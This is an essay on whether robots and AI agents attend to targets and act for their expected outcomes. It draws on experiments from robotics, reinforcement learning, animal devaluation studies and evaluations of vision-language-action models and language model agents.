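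No part of R1 contained this whole sequence. The two vision systems had no electronic connection, and the second started only because the first had changed what was in front of it. Rodney Brooks called this "communication through the world", and Herbert, the can-collecting robot from his laboratory, worked in much the same way. R1 could cope with bricks that arrived at different speeds, positions and angles. If a person moved the brick while the arm was approaching, the arm followed it, which Kopp and Gärdenfors say gave an especially strong impression of purpose.

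With two bricks on the belt, R1 often failed to grasp either. The arm went towards one brick and then the other, seemingly at random. Kopp and Gärdenfors give no success rates, so it is hard to know how often this happened. R1 failed because both bricks matched its rule for approaching a brick, and it had no internal state that marked one of them as its target. It didn't need such a state with a single brick on the belt, because there was only one possible target.

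Kopp and Gärdenfors conclude that a robot with vision can attend only if it can identify the relevant objects in a scene, select one, direct its sensors towards it, and maintain its focus on it. They mean the kind of attention in which the agent chooses what to attend to, rather than having its attention caught by a sudden event. For example, someone looking for chanterelles in a forest is attending to yellow mushrooms even if there are none there.

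Keeping attention on an object includes following it when it moves and when something briefly hides it. The robot needs a representation that links the object's different appearances and lasts while the object is out of sight. Kopp and Gärdenfors compare a cat and a snake. A cat that sees a mouse run behind a curtain expects it to come out at the other side. A snake strikes by sight or by sensing heat, then follows the wounded mouse by smell, and finally finds its head by touch. Even if the mouse dies in full view, the snake follows the scent trail to reach it. Kopp and Gärdenfors suspect that a snake would do as badly with two mice as R1 did with two bricks, though they admit they have no evidence for this.

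They claim that a robot that meets the four conditions has a minimal form of intentionality, because its behaviour depends on an internally represented goal (the object and its value to the robot) and not just on current sensor input. They also say that the conditions fit Cohen and Levesque's idea of intention as choice with commitment. Their borderline case is the Vision Car, a robot that collected coloured balls and delivered them to a goal position. The colours stood for different values, and the car could drop a ball it was carrying to go after a more valuable one.

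### Whether a missile seeker passes

The four conditions are easy to apply to other machines, but the results are awkward. A missile that steers towards the strongest source of heat fails the test for the same reason as R1, because a flare that burns hotter than the aircraft's engine will draw it away. Now suppose engineers give it a seeker that compares each heat source with stored profiles of aircraft, settles on one source, turns its sensor to keep that source in the centre, and predicts where the source will reappear if it passes behind a cloud. This missile meets all four conditions, since it identifies, selects, directs and maintains, and it even ignores distractions.

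Object-tracking software comes close to meeting all four conditions. A program that finds the people in a video and follows one of them through a crowd has no sensor to turn, but it could be connected to a motorised camera. It would then meet all four if it selected its own target, for example by following whoever is walking fastest, instead of following a person chosen by an operator.

Kopp and Gärdenfors could accept these results, since they say that intentionality comes in levels and that theirs is the lowest. It also seems reasonable to say that the better seeker attends to the aircraft, since this explains why it ignores the flare. But it is much less plausible that the seeker is already acting on purpose.

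The word "intentionality" is part of the trouble. Kopp and Gärdenfors cite the philosopher Franz Brentano, who used it to mean the directedness of mental states, their being about something. A state inside the tracker may well be about a particular person in the crowd, but acting intentionally also requires that the following have a purpose. The tracker's state stands for a person and not for any outcome, such as finding out where the person lives, and it never leads to anything but following. The missile's following does lead to something further, but one would still have to show that a state inside the missile stands for hitting the aircraft.

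Kopp and Gärdenfors also make claims about selection that go beyond the four conditions. They hold that a system's goals should determine what it attends to, and that a system with conflicting goals needs a way to rank them. For example, a visitor to an unfamiliar town notices restaurants when hungry and hotels when tired. If the second condition required this kind of selection, the missile would fail it, because its makers fixed what counts as a target and nothing that happens in flight can change that. The Vision Car would come closer to meeting it, although its builders fixed the value of each colour. This stricter reading also fits better with Wu's view that a change of intention changes what the agent attends to.

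### Three grades of control

On the stricter reading, an agent must control its attention, not just have attention. In *There Is No Agency Without Attention*, Bello and Bridewell (2017) use this difference to classify agents into three grades, control0, control1 and control2, which they loosely associate with thermostats, deer and people.

Control0 covers cruise control, autopilots and, in Bello and Bridewell's view, essentially every AI system that acts in the world. Such a system uses a fixed set of variables and a fixed, possibly learned, mapping from situations to actions. If two actions conflict, a built-in ordering or a random choice determines which one it performs. Bello and Bridewell deny that these systems select actions, because the mapping determines what happens. R1 is a Control0 system, and an RL agent that only looks up the best-rated move would be one too.

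Control1 requires a way to decide what to do when the mapping gives no answer. When a thirsty deer at a stream smells a bear, whether she drinks or runs depends on several factors, including how far away she judges safety to be. Bello and Bridewell's machine example is Soar, a long-standing architecture for building agents. In each cycle, Soar can apply only one operator, or basic step. When its preferences don't determine which one to apply, it opens a separate workspace and simulates the result of each, while continuing to monitor its surroundings. It then uses the new information about its situation to choose.

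At the level of control2, the agent can also reason about the principles it acts on and protect its choices from distraction. For example, a hungry man without his wallet is standing in front of a sandwich. A control0 system with a rule for reducing hunger would take the sandwich. The man can recall that stealing is wrong, ask whether taking the sandwich would be stealing, realise that it would not be if he had permission, and offer to pay later. He can also knowingly break the rule against stealing. To avoid distraction, someone who has decided to eat healthily and knows how they react to doughnuts can stay away from the café that sells them. This requires knowledge of how one's own attention works, which a control1 agent lacks because its attention is "directed only accidentally".

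Bello and Bridewell give six requirements that together are enough for a rich capacity for attention. Attention must be limited, so that selecting some things leaves others out. It must be able to turn outwards to an object or inwards to a memory, and to be captured by an event or directed by the agent. It must give what it selects an advantage in further processing over what it leaves out, and help different processes work together on the same thing. It must also help make its target consciously accessible, or at least available to the system in a way that does a similar job. They find that Soar satisfies the requirements about limits, direction and capture, but lacks anything resembling conscious access.

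Bello and Bridewell's own architecture, ARCADIA, is meant to satisfy all six and to support control2. To do this, it needs a separation between information that could become consciously available and information that could not, an attention mechanism that influences which items do become available, and explicit knowledge about control that can influence that mechanism. The focus of attention organises the other processes by changing what they work on. When the focus is on the sandwich and the rule against stealing, memory can supply exceptions to the rule, reasoning can check whether anyone has given permission, and simulation can work out what would happen if the man took the sandwich. When the focus moves to the exit, the same processes take up different material. Bello and Bridewell state that ARCADIA provides all of this, but their 2017 article includes no experiment with it, so the article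 describes a design without showing that the system has these abilities.

The top grade also seems to require more than intentional action does. Bello and Bridewell are mainly interested in responsibility, and they introduce conscious access because of a sleepwalker who drove to his in-laws' house, killed someone and was acquitted. An agent we can hold responsible may well need explicit norms. But someone who hums or doodles on purpose consults no norms, and neither does a cat stalking a pigeon. If any of these actions is intentional, control1 with some protection against distraction may be enough for intentional action.

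### A simulated robot that resisted distraction

Garforth, McHale and Meehan (2006), in *Executive attention, task selection and attention-based learning*, built a machine of roughly this intermediate kind, based on Norman and Shallice's model of human attention. In that model, well-learned actions run automatically, and a supervisory system intervenes when the wrong one is about to be selected. A network of about 1,000 artificial neurons controlled their simulated robot, which had two distance sensors, eight smell sensors, two wheels and a gripper. Its task was to find food, pick it up and take it home.

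In the automatic part of the network, each behaviour, such as turning towards food, had an activity level that depended on what the robot sensed. A unit called the contention scheduler let the most active behaviour control the wheels and gripper. A separate working memory held the behaviour that the current plan required, and a monitor compared it with the one in control. If they differed, a modulator strengthened the intended behaviour and weakened the other. The modulator only shifted the balance, so a behaviour triggered by a strong enough stimulus, such as an obstacle, could still take control.

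The researchers tested the robot by placing more food near its path while it was carrying food home. The new food raised the activity of turning towards food until the scheduler selected it, and the robot began to turn. The monitor registered the mismatch, the modulator suppressed the turn, and the robot continued home after a barely visible swerve. The modulator's activity also triggered a learning signal, which over two or three seconds strengthened a connection through which heading home inhibits turning towards food. When the researchers moved the food closer, the modulator had to intervene again briefly. After that, the robot passed the food without intervention.

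Garforth and colleagues then removed one connection at a time and compared the results with disorders of attention in people.

| Connection removed | What happened | Human parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Modulator to learning signal | The robot resisted the food but never learned to do so automatically | None named |
| Modulator to scheduler | The robot went to the food although the monitor had registered the error | Utilisation behaviour, such as reaching for a cup after agreeing not to |
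| Activity of competing behaviours to monitor | The robot dithered between food and home, and took over eight seconds to learn | Another form of utilisation behaviour, or akinesia, an inability to act |
| Intended behaviour to monitor | The monitor treated every action as a mistake | Akinesia with awareness that something needs doing |
| Selected behaviour to monitor | The robot went to the food and registered no error | Capture error, such as dressing for bed instead of dinner |

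The parallels are suggestive, but Garforth and colleagues based the network on a model of these same disorders, tested it on one task with one kind of distraction, and matched the results to human cases by judgement. The experiments are more useful as evidence about the robot. They show that a stored record of the robot's task influenced its behaviour despite a stimulus that would otherwise have determined what it did. That is close to the role Wu gives to intention, which he argues in *Movements of the Mind. Post 3* is a type of memory. The experiments also show that an observer can tell little from outside, because the robot that could not learn looked normal at first.

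The robot did not form the intention, however. Garforth and colleagues had not built the unit that generates plans in the full Norman and Shallice model, and they entered the sequence of intended behaviours themselves. The robot kept to this plan but could not have made it or given it up.

### Agents with a model of their own attention

A system that directs its attention may do better if it keeps track of where its attention is. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has proposed that the brain does this with an "attention schema", a simplified model of its own attention, just as it uses a model of the body to control movement. In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) tested whether such a model helps a reinforcement learning agent.

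Their agent played a game on a grid of 10 by 10 pixels. A ball appeared in the top row and fell one row at a time, first diagonally and then straight down, so that its landing place was hard to predict. The agent moved a paddle along the bottom row to catch it. Random noise covered the grid, giving each pixel a 50% chance of being black at every step. Only the agent's "spotlight", a square of 3 by 3 pixels, was free of noise. The agent had to move the spotlight, which began on the ball. It gained half a point for each step when the spotlight contained the ball and lost half a point for each step when it did not. It also gained 2 points for a catch and lost 2 for a miss.

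The attention schema was a second grid that showed only where the spotlight was. After 150,000 training games, agents with this grid averaged about 3.5 out of 5 for tracking and 0.8 out of 2 for catching. These scores mean they kept the ball in the spotlight about 85% of the time and caught it in about 70% of games. Agents trained without the grid scored only about 0.4 for tracking, which means they kept the ball in the spotlight 54% of the time. Switching off the grid after training also made performance much worse.

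The second result is less surprising than the first, since any network is likely to perform worse if it loses an input it has learned to use. An obvious objection to the first result is that agents without the grid lacked information they needed. Wilterson and Graziano reply that the information was there, because the spotlight was the only patch of the picture without noise. They concede that a larger or longer-trained network might have found it. So the experiment shows that a small network learns much more easily when its input includes the location of its attention, but it doesn't show that an agent needs that input.

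Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, asked whether an agent would develop such a model for itself. They replaced the second grid with one containing a black square that the agent could move independently of the spotlight. Moving the square earned no direct reward. The agent learned to use it to keep track of the spotlight, and scored 3.74 out of 4 for tracking and 1.73 out of 2 for catching, about as good as an agent with the built-in version. When the researchers made the square move at random, the scores fell to 0.93 and −0.03, and the share of balls caught fell from about 93% to about half. An agent trained without the second grid scored −0.39 and −0.84.

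The square supplied hints about the spotlight's position that the picture lacked, though it did not copy the spotlight's movements. A separate network could work out the spotlight's exact position from the square alone in 61% of cases, from the picture alone in 60%, and from both together in 81%. The square was most useful when the noise was at 50%. When the noise turned every pixel outside the spotlight black, the spotlight was easy to see and scrambling the square did little harm. It seems that a model of its own attention helps a system when that attention is hard to track, but that not every attending system needs one.

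Both experiments rewarded the agent directly for keeping its spotlight on the ball, so it is hard to say whether the agent attended to the ball in order to catch it. In preliminary runs, Piefke and colleagues rewarded only catches. Learning took far longer, but after 80,000 rounds of training the agent scored about 1.25, or roughly 80% of balls caught. In those runs, attending to the ball was useful only for catching it. Neither experiment included a second ball, so the agents had to direct and maintain their attention but never had to choose between two similar targets and ignore the other, which R1 could not do.

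Other researchers have applied the idea to teams of agents. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of connecting an attention mechanism to a module that might control it. The agents had to avoid ghosts or clean a maze together. They did best when the module learned to predict the agent's attention and could switch parts of it off, but the advantage was marginal and the results were preliminary.

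Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, unexpectedly found that an attention schema mainly made a network's attention easier for other networks to read. They trained networks to classify pictures and recorded each network's pattern of attention. Other networks then had to tell real patterns from shuffled ones, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was 52.8% when neither network had a schema, 54.6% when only the judging network had one, 70.6% when only the network that produced the pattern had one, and 80.9% when both did. The schema did not improve the classification of pictures.

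Part of that effect may arise because sparser attention patterns are easier to tell from shuffled ones. The schema networks also contained a mask that set some of their attention scores to zero, and the researchers recorded the scores after the mask was applied. In a further experiment, two networks coloured in a picture together, earning points for new pixels and losing out when they chose the same ones. Pairs with schemas averaged 2.04 points, mixed pairs 1.91 and pairs without schemas 1.76.

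### Why transformer attention is something else

The last two studies used the attention mechanism of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Every such model contains dozens of "attention" layers, which might suggest that it attends to things because of how it is built.

An attention layer works on a list of items, such as the tokens of a text or the patches of a picture. For each item it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one item with the keys of the others and mixes their values accordingly. Liu and colleagues give the standard formula:

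Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the items, and d_k is the length of a key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, in the sentence "The robot took the can from the desk because it was empty", the scaled scores for the word "it" might be 3 for "can", 1 for "robot" and 0 for "desk". With only these three words included, the weights would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the layer's output for "it" would consist mostly of information from "can".

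This is a kind of selection. Farrell and colleagues argue that it resembles attention in the brain in an important way, because both give some features more influence than others over later processing and so over behaviour. They also stress that the mechanisms are very different and that researchers disagree about how similar the two are.

One difference that matters for intentional action is that the layer doesn't select one target for the whole system. Farrell and colleagues' network divided a picture into 256 patches and added one item for the whole picture. Each of these 257 items had a weight for every item, including itself, which makes 66,049 weights, and the network had six such sets. A large language model has many sets in each layer, and they may all give the most weight to different items at the same moment. None of these sets corresponds to the one can the robot is going for.

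The attention weights also need not persist. The layer computes them from whatever input it receives, and nothing in the formula would keep them on the same item at the next step if something more conspicuous appeared. What a layer selects may not guide any action, either. A network that labels a picture as a golf ball may have computed hundreds of thousands of attention weights, but it has not selected the ball in order to do anything with it. Kopp and Gärdenfors's conditions, like Wu's account, concern what the whole system singles out and then acts on.

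A system made of transformers could still attend in that sense, as Garforth and colleagues' robot did without any transformer layers. Suppose a language model agent has to repair one file in a large program. It opens the file and runs a test, and the output includes an alarming but irrelevant warning about another file. If its next tool calls keep returning to the first file, it has selected a target and stayed with it, regardless of how its layers produced that behavior. One could test this much as Garforth and colleagues tested their robot, by making the warning more and more conspicuous and then deleting the task description from the agent's text. If the agent resists the warning only while the description is there, the description serves the same function as the robot's working memory, and someone else supplied it, as with the robot's plan.

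## Choosing actions for their expected outcomes

When a robot moves its gripper towards a can it has selected, it may be choosing the movement for its outcome or acting out of habit. An observer can't tell which while conditions stay the same as in training. Psychologists have the same problem with animals and deal with it by changing either the value of the outcome or the connection between the action and the outcome.

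### Devaluation and contingency tests

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, restate their 1990 criterion that an animal's action warrants an intentional explanation only if experiments show that it results from a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action causes that outcome, combined rationally. This is close to Davidson's pair of a want and a belief. If a rat presses a lever because it wants food and believes that pressing produces it, the rat should press less once it no longer wants that food, which tests the desire, and once pressing no longer produces food, which tests the belief.

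*Investigating habits* describes an early experiment of the first kind, by Adams. Rats learned to press a lever for food. Adams then paired the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so that the rats came to dislike it. When the rats returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, those with only moderate training pressed it less than they had before the food lost its value. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* explains that with extended practice, such actions can become habits, which no longer depend on a representation of the goal.

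The lever must deliver no food during the test. Otherwise, a rat that pressed, tasted the food and felt disgust would soon press less even if it had no idea beforehand what pressing would bring. Without food, any immediate difference in pressing must come from combining two things the rat learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is now bad.

Satiety, like nausea, can lower an outcome's value. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice earned one flavour of a liquid food by pressing a lever and received another flavour elsewhere. Before each test they could drink one of the two flavours for 45 minutes. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the earned flavour than after drinking the other, so a full stomach doesn't explain the difference. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports a version with two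 levers and two rewards. After having their fill of one reward, the rats favoured the lever for the other during the first five minutes, when neither lever delivered anything.

The second half of the criterion concerns contingency, meaning whether the outcome depends on the action. An omission schedule can test this by giving the animal food only if it does not respond. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal came before food, and pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. The pigeon gradually stopped, so the signal came before food again, and it went back to pecking. It completed two of these cycles in 40 trials. The pigeon returned to pecking after trials in which *not* pecking had brought food, which is hard to explain by any belief that pecking causes food. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had suggested that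 an animal might keep such a false belief because it still gets food now and then.

Heyes and Dickinson point out that evolution makes an animal's behaviour look rational in its normal surroundings, so only abnormal surroundings can show whether the animal's own psychology is rational. Pecking at signs of food, for example, is a good policy outside the laboratory. Training likewise makes a machine's behaviour look rational under the conditions it was trained for, so engineers have to test it under different conditions to find out whether the machine itself chooses rationally.

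A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one. Dickinson and Dawson found that rats change how hard they work for sugar solution when they become thirsty instead of hungry, but only if they have already had the solution while thirsty. A rat without that experience would fail the test because it had not yet learned the solution's value when thirsty. Similarly, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that weak devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Long practice also does not reliably produce habits in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five attempts between 2011 and 2016 that failed to produce them this way.

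### Model-free and model-based control

The psychologists' distinction has a fairly close counterpart in reinforcement learning. A model-free agent stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and corrects it after each experience:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The expression in square brackets is the error used to train DQN, the Atari-playing agent. The learning rate α determines how much each error changes the stored value. The updated value is a single number, with no record of whether it came from sugar, cans or points.

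A model-based agent stores two other things: the probability T(s′ | s, a) that an action leads to each possible new state, and the reward R(s′) in that state. It calculates the action's value when it needs it:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a)[R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The sum runs over the possible new states, and "max" picks the best action available in each. Butlin gives the example of R-Max, an algorithm that keeps one table of where actions lead and another of rewards. It calculates the total reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first action of the best sequence.

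Suppose each agent can press a left lever for a drink worth 10 or a right lever for a drink worth 6, and the trial then ends. After long training, both agents press left. The experimenters then make the left drink worthless, and both agents taste it away from the levers. The model-based agent changes one entry in its reward table. Its next calculation gives 0 for left and 6 for right, so it switches to the right lever at once.

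Tasting the drink doesn't change the model-free agent's stored value for *pressing left*, which is still 10. It presses left and gets 0. If α is 0.1, the value falls by a tenth of the error:

10 + 0.1 × (0 − 10) = 9

Four more disappointing presses lower the value to 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and 5.90. The value drops below 6 only after the fifth such press (10 × 0.9⁵), and the agent then presses right.

The essential difference is that after the drink loses its value, a model-based agent needs no new trials to adjust, while a model-free agent needs at least one, even with a learning rate of 1. If the left lever delivers nothing during the test, as in Adams's experiment, the value the model-free agent assigns to pressing it falls in the same way whether or not the drink has lost its value. Experimenters therefore compare the animal with others, or with itself on another day, instead of just counting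 how soon it stops pressing.

Changes in contingency separate the two kinds of agent less clearly. If the left lever stops working, the model-based agent also has to discover this, and it may need several presses to revise its table of probabilities. After that it has an advantage, because any plan that uses the lever loses its value in the agent's next calculation, while a model-free agent has to relearn the value of each earlier step.

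Looking ahead takes a lot of computation. With four actions available at each step, there are over a million sequences of ten actions, and each can have several outcomes if chance is involved. An agent that stores values in advance doesn't have to search through these sequences. This helps explain why animals rely on habits where conditions are stable, and why engineers often build agents that do the same.

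### Whether forward search amounts to acting for reasons

Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) argues that systems which use a model to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* quotes the central step, which is that model-based systems represent which states follow from which actions and how valuable those states are, and use this information to choose. They therefore act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals". In the example, the fact that the left lever leads to a particular drink counts in favour of pressing it as long as the drink is worth 10. If either the fact or the value changes, the choice changes too. Larry's trip to the barber similarly depended on the haircut and not on the soda.

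Dung objects that Butlin has described goal-directed control, while philosophers usually mean something more by acting for reasons. On the traditional view, reasons belong to the person and not to a mechanism inside them. When someone reaches for a cup, their motor system may compare the likely results of several movements. The person cannot experience or reflect on these calculations, so it would be strange to call the results the person's reasons.

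Butlin's defenders could reply that a simple model-based agent has no separate level of this kind. All of its decisions come from the search, so there is no larger agent from which the search is hidden. This reply is only partly convincing, because the absence of a larger agent may equally mean that there is no one to have the reason.

The first of the two conditions in Dung's positive proposal is that the system has beliefs. Its information must be separate enough from its motivation to combine with different goals, must have some internal structure, such as elements that stand for objects and properties, and must respond to new evidence. R-Max does quite well on separation, since its table of where actions lead would also work with a new table of rewards. It does badly on structure because it treats each state as a table row with no parts. Dung thinks some present or near-future model-based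 systems might qualify.

The second condition is the ability to reflect on one's reasons and to endorse or reject them. Dung holds that the two conditions together are enough for intentional agency, but leaves open whether both are necessary. If reflection were necessary, a cat that gives up stalking a pigeon when a dog arrives would not be acting intentionally, and perhaps a small child wouldn't either. It seems better to treat reflection as a requirement for a more demanding kind of agency. On that view, Butlin's argument supports the modest conclusion that the machine's action has a goal and that the machine's own representation of that goal controls the action.

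Butlin's requirement that agents learn raises a different problem. A planner with a programmer's model can run the same search as one that learned its model. If the reasons for acting lie in the facts that the search uses, it is hard to see why the source of those facts matters. Butlin's best answer is probably that facts count in favour of an action only relative to a goal, and that a system acquires its goals through learning.

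*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that agents can have intent without any model of consequences, although the everyday idea of intent suggests planning. Human habits give this view some support, since someone who locks the front door every morning without thinking still does it on purpose and can say why. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position, that the essential property of an agent is its ability to model what would result from its actions. On this view, a purely model-free system would not be an agent.

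The example of someone locking the front door out of habit doesn't show that habit alone is enough for intentional action. If a plumber is coming and needs the door open, the person will usually leave it unlocked, or will at least recognise the mistake after locking it. The person has both the habit and knowledge of what locking does, whereas a purely model-free agent has only the habit.

### How a model-free learner can pass for a planner

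In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced a two-step task that seemed to offer a way to detect planning from choices alone. A person first chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to second stage X 70% of the time and to second stage Y 30% of the time, and option B does the opposite. At X or Y the person chooses again and may win money. The chances of winning change slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

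Trials with an unusual transition help distinguish model-free from model-based learning. Suppose someone chooses A, happens to land in Y, and wins. A simple model-free learner credits the win to A and tends to choose A again. A model-based learner uses the win as evidence that Y is currently good, and tends to switch to B because B is more likely to lead to Y. People's choices showed a mixture of both patterns.

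In 2015, Thomas Akam and colleagues used simulations to show that a learner can produce the second pattern without planning. They studied simplified versions of the task, suited to animals, in which one second-stage state yields much more reward than the other for a while and then the two swap. Such a learner can treat the result of the last trial as part of its present situation. Over many trials, it learns through ordinary model-free updates that B yields high reward in the situation "just won at Y" and that A does in the situation "just won at X". It then switches to B after the unusual win by looking up a stored value, without calculating where B leads.

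In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind used a model-free method to train a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from one step to the next, on many rounds of the two-step task. The network's input included its previous action and reward. After they froze its weights, the network still adapted to wins and losses through changes in its activity, and its choices looked model-based. A network trained by a model-free method may therefore not choose actions in a model-free way, and finding out whether it searches ahead requires examining its internal computations.

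Sensitivity to devaluation is harder to imitate in this way if the change is new. The learner in Akam's simulations had encountered "just won at Y" many times, but it would have no stored response to Y's prize becoming worthless. If its training had included frequent devaluations, it could have learned a rule for those too. Whether a test is good therefore depends on the machine's training history, which experimenters know much better for some machines than for others.

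### Robots with a new target or instruction

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Developers typically take a model trained on pictures and text and train it further on recorded demonstrations. Many test the result on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Leading models succeed in over 90% of cases, but the test tasks are almost identical to the training tasks.

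In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the tasks. One instruction was to pick up the salad dressing and put it in the basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing, the arm reached for the place where the bottle normally stood and closed on nothing. It even fetched the dressing when the instruction was "xxx". When they moved the objects to new positions, OpenVLA and π0 failed every attempt on one set of tasks, while the newer π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts.

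Moving the bottle resembles a contingency test, since the old movement no longer leads to the old result. Changing the instruction comes closest to devaluation, assuming the instruction determines which outcome the robot values. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked robots for tomato sauce in a scene where they had been trained to pick up the soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to keep picking up the soup.

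Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this more fully in *When Vision Overrides Language*, using 50 new but feasible tasks in familiar scenes. They recorded how often the gripper touched the object named in the instruction, how often the robot completed the new task, and how often it completed the task from training instead.

| Model | Touched the requested object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
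|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The robots might have failed because the new tasks were too difficult. To check this, Fang and colleagues took one group of tasks and removed the objects that the robots had learned to pick up there. With the same instructions, average success rose from 20% to 40%, so the presence of the old targets caused at least some of the failures. They also ran the original tasks without any instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of them, but only 10% in the group where every task used the same scene and only an instruction could indicate what to do.

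In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models' tendency to go to locations from their training has more than one source. They gave six models a new instruction in scenes that originally had a different task. Three models went to the place the original task required, as if they had not received a new instruction. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 responded to the new instruction, but went to where the requested object had been during training.

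π0.5 is the most interesting case, because the network had registered where the object was. When Zhang and colleagues moved an object, the model's internal attention from the object's name shifted to the new position, yet the arm mostly went to the old one. They then blocked one of two routes by which the instruction influences movement. Along the first, the instruction affects how the network processes the image, and the image then guides the arm. Along the second, the instruction acts on the movement directly. The unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. With the route through the image blocked it never did, and with the direct route blocked it did so 64 times.

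In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts even without the direct route. That route caused many of the errors, yet it was almost unnecessary in familiar conditions, where both routes led to the same place. This looks rather like a habit competing with a more flexible process, and high scores on familiar tasks could hide the competition. Zhang and colleagues also suppressed the direct route and strengthened the other one, without further training, and success with moved objects rose from 16.6% to 40.8% on one set of tasks. Still, the other route only tracks where an object is, so it doesn't follow that π0.5 represents what will happen when it reaches the object.

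A new instruction can also arrive while the arm is already moving. *DeRail* (2026) tested five robot models this way and found that later changes generally reduced success more. On one set of tasks, π0.5 completed the new task in 90.0% of cases when the change came at step 10 and in 34.4% when it came at step 25. The success rate of the most robust model, LingBot-VA, fell from 94.4% to 58.9%. On a second set, all five models had success rates below 1% after the latest changes. The researchers also trained a model on the instruction "remain still", but when its gripper was close to an object, it often carried on and tried to grasp it.

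To fix this, they computed the movements the model would make under the new instruction and under a competing one, then exaggerated the difference. This raised π0.5's success rate from 5.8% to 54.6% for mid-range changes on the second set. The model must therefore have been distinguishing between the instructions, but too weakly to override the camera input.

A more ordinary explanation for some failures after a change of instruction is the robot's starting position. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed in *Causeway* that a robot may reliably complete a task from its usual starting positions but not from the position where another task left it. A robot in that position could fail even if the new instruction fully controlled what it was attempting. As with the thirsty rats, the experimenter has to make sure that the subject could have passed the test.

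Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, changed the weight of objects but not their positions, so that the same movement could have a different outcome. In one task, a mug's weight rose from 16.5 grams to 186.1 grams when it was full of coffee. People lift heavier objects more slowly, but most of the six vision-language-action models tested lifted them much as before, and success declined. Three models did move differently, but in response to the changed wording or picture rather than the weight.

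Most of these robots do not have habits in the sense that a model-free agent does, because they learned by copying demonstrations and not from reward. But their behaviour has the weakness that devaluation tests are designed to detect. In familiar scenes, their actions depend heavily on what they did there before and much less on which outcome someone now wants. The results for π0.5 suggest that this is a matter of degree, and that a robot can contain the information it needs and still not act on it.

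### Outcome tests on language model agents

Language model agents respond to a change of instruction much better than these robots do and might easily pass a devaluation test, but it would be hard to decide what passing showed. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, discuss a similar problem with questionnaires. GPT-4 scored as highly anxious after reading about a traumatic event, but a model trained on human writing could give those answers just by extrapolating from how people respond in it. They examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced comparable states in them, and none had excluded this explanation.

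Telling an agent that an outcome has become worthless raises the same doubt, because its training text is full of people who stop pursuing things that lose their value. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish changes caused by such descriptions from changes caused by the consequences of the machine's own actions. They also point out that a machine has an advantage over a rat as an experimental subject, because researchers can compare it with an identical copy that lacks one part of its history.

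*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) varies the contingency between answers and rewards by comparing two copies of a language model. One copy had a 90% chance of reward after a particular sequence of answers and a 10% chance after any other. The second copy received the same rewards at the same times, whatever it answered. Both copies therefore got the same amount of reward, but only the first controlled its rewards through its answers. The experiment examined how such control affects later learning. It did not test whether a trained agent stops acting when its action stops working, but the same design could be used to do so.

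*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) comes closer to varying the value of an outcome. Seven language models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Each task came in two versions that differed only in what would happen if the work succeeded, such as whose lives it would save. Judges who did not know the consequences compared the results to see whether a model did better work for the outcome it preferred. The study reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour.

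That is some evidence against control by outcomes, but not very strong evidence. A model may write as well as it can in both versions, so that a better outcome could not improve its writing. Pressing a lever takes a rat time and effort, and in the two-lever experiments the rat also has an alternative. A test that made the model choose between two outcomes would be more like these experiments.

The grid-world experiments in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* did measure choices of action. The agent performed well when the researchers rearranged a grid without making it harder, and when it had to achieve one goal to reach another. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals also affected it, which resembles the robots' trouble with their old targets.

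A closer equivalent of Adams's experiment would give an agent two tools, one that produces a detailed price list and one that produces a shorter list. After many rounds in which the detailed list has served it better, the agent finds a copy of that list in a shared folder and sees that the prices are wrong. Nobody mentions the tools. A copy of the agent instead finds errors in an unrelated file. If only the first agent switches tools on its next call, before the usual tool has given it a bad result, then the lower value of the outcome has changed its choice.

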